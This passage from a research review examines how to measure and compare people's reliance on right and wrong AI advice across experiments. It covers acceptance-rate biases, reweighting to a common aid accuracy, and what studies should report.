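The accuracy of 0.52 for the headlines comes from counting "unsure" answers as wrong, as Berger and colleagues did, following the original researchers. The AI, ChatGPT 3.5, correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines. Of the 20 true ones, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. That makes 21 right answers out of 40. If Berger and colleagues had counted only the headlines on which the AI gave a verdict, its accuracy would have been around 80%. In at least 13 of the 19 "errors" in this dataset, the AI gave no verdict to follow.

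When the unaided answers came from other people, Berger and colleagues inferred acceptance from the adoption rate for each case and replaced negative rates with zero. Replacing them biases the average upwards, especially when few people judge each case, as with the hotel reviews.

Suppose people ignored the AI and guessed, with five judging each review without advice and five judging it with advice. By chance, the group with advice would agree with the AI more often on some reviews and less often on others. Because the method counts every decrease as zero but keeps every increase, the average acceptance rate would be about 19% instead of zero. The same bias affects right and wrong advice, so it can make people look both more willing to follow the AI and less able to tell good advice from bad. The bias is much smaller for the book and beer reviews, which about 90 people judged in each condition.

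Using people's own first answers as the baseline avoids this bias but can create another. In the colonoscopy study, doctors diagnosed each video twice, at least two weeks apart. If a doctor's diagnosis changed through ordinary variation in judgement and happened to match the AI's advice, the change would count as accepting that advice.

The overall acceptance rates are therefore rough averages over different tasks, people and methods. They also can't show how acceptance changes with accuracy, because the studies differed in other ways too. The AI that judged hotel reviews was more accurate than the one that predicted rearrest, but the participants, cases and method of inferring acceptance also differed.

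### Reweighting to a common accuracy

Researchers can compare two experiments by calculating the final accuracy each would have produced with the same aid accuracy. To calculate it, they put the chosen aid accuracy and each experiment's f_R and f_W into the formula at the start of this section.

For a two-option task, they can do this even if a paper reports only final accuracy F, agreement A and the aid's accuracy a:

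f_R = (F + A + a − 1) ÷ 2a

f_W = (A − F + 1 − a) ÷ 2(1 − a)

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, for example, F was 63.9%, A was 69.5% and a was 75%. These figures give an f_R of 72% and an f_W of 61%, which match the published results. The method is less reliable for very accurate aids, because at an accuracy of 95%, an error of half a percentage point in F or A changes the calculated f_W by five points.

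Reweighting corrects for the mix of right and wrong advice, but it assumes that people would respond the same way to an aid with a different accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues' lie-detection experiment can be used to test this assumption. Participants were close to guessing among three contestants, so when they disagreed with an AI of accuracy a, it was right with probability a and they were right with probability (1 − a)/2. If they switched to the AI's answer at random, each switch would change their accuracy by a − (1 − a)/2 on average. The table predicts the results for all three versions of the AI using the switch rates from the groups with the 20%-accurate version (22% when its accuracy was not disclosed and 14% when it was).

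| AI accuracy | Predicted change, not disclosed | Actual change | Predicted change, disclosed | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −4 | −5 | −3 | about 0 |
| 40% | +2 | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| 60% | +9 | +10 | +6 | +10 |

Without disclosure, the prediction for the 60%-accurate AI is almost right, because people switched about equally often with each version. The prediction error at 40% may come from the transcripts, since each version had a different set of five. With disclosure, the prediction for the 60%-accurate AI is a little over half the actual gain. People who knew that the AI was right 60% of the time switched on 23% of decisions instead of 14%, and reweighting can't explain that increase. Schoeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that reliance may depend on the quality of the AI's recommendations.

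How much such a change matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. With the detailed display in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, f_W was 24% at 65% reliability and 35% at 90%. If we treat reliability as accuracy, a researcher who assumed that f_W stayed at 24% would overestimate final accuracy at 90% by only about one percentage point. But they would predict 2.4 accepted errors per 100 recommendations instead of 3.5, an underestimate of almost a third.

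Studies run at different accuracies can also use different cases. On the low-confidence questions in Xu and colleagues' experiment, seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though only the first gain was significant. The model was right on 37.7% of these questions, so the average gain was 9.9 points. Reweighting to the model's 68.9% accuracy on the full test set gives 13.6 points. This would be a poor prediction of the gain on the full set, because the model was more confident on most of those questions and people needed less help with them.

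Reweighting can also magnify uncertainty. Suppose 100 people each see two errors from a 95%-accurate aid, and the standard error of their average f_W is 3.8 points. That error contributes 0.05 × 3.8 = 0.2 points of uncertainty to their final accuracy. If a researcher reweights the result to an aid accuracy of 60%, the contribution rises to 1.5 points, because f_W has eight times as much weight.

Guo and colleagues' framework offers another way to compare experiments. It scores people against an ideal decision-maker who uses the same aid, which accounts for what was achievable with that aid. However, when an aid is right 99% of the time, a person using it can improve on its accuracy by at most one percentage point. Dividing losses by such a small possible gain makes even minor mistakes look large.

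A synthesis could also estimate how f_R and f_W change with accuracy, rather than assume they stay constant. That would require more experiments that vary accuracy on the same task and report both rates. Experiments that each use a different task and a single accuracy can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the task.

### What a study needs to report

Vaccaro and colleagues call for common standards for experiments on people working with AI. They want researchers to report how well people and the AI perform separately and together, and to share raw data and interaction logs in an open repository. Comparing overreliance across studies requires more detail than this.

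| What to report | What readers need it for |
|---|---|
| The aid's accuracy on the trials participants saw, and how "unsure" answers were counted | working out the mix of right and wrong advice |
| Error trials per participant, and the number of different errors | judging how precise f_W is and whether it applies to other errors |
| f_R and f_W for every condition | calculating effects on any scale and at other accuracies |
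| Unaided accuracy, separately for cases the aid gets right and wrong | separating the aid's influence from coincidental agreement |
| Whether and when participants got feedback | judging whether they could learn the aid's accuracy |
| The exact wording of any stated accuracy | comparing what participants expected with what they experienced |
| Answers from every trial | recalculating any of these figures |

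Researchers often report only one of the two follow rates. In Raees and Papangelis' review, more studies reported overreliance than underreliance. If a study reports only a fall in f_W, readers cannot tell whether the intervention would help or harm with a more accurate aid.

A useful trial-level dataset has one row for every answer. Each row identifies the participant, the case, the condition and the position in the session, and gives the right answer, the aid's advice, the participant's first answer if there was one, and the final answer. The dataset should also include excluded participants, with the reason for each exclusion, so that others can check whether the exclusions removed the people who followed the most advice.

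Few trial-level datasets are public, according to Berger, Burton and colleagues. They found trial-level data for three studies with feedback, so they could check whether people's behaviour changed during the session. People learned to agree with the better-performing AI, but only when they had informative signals.
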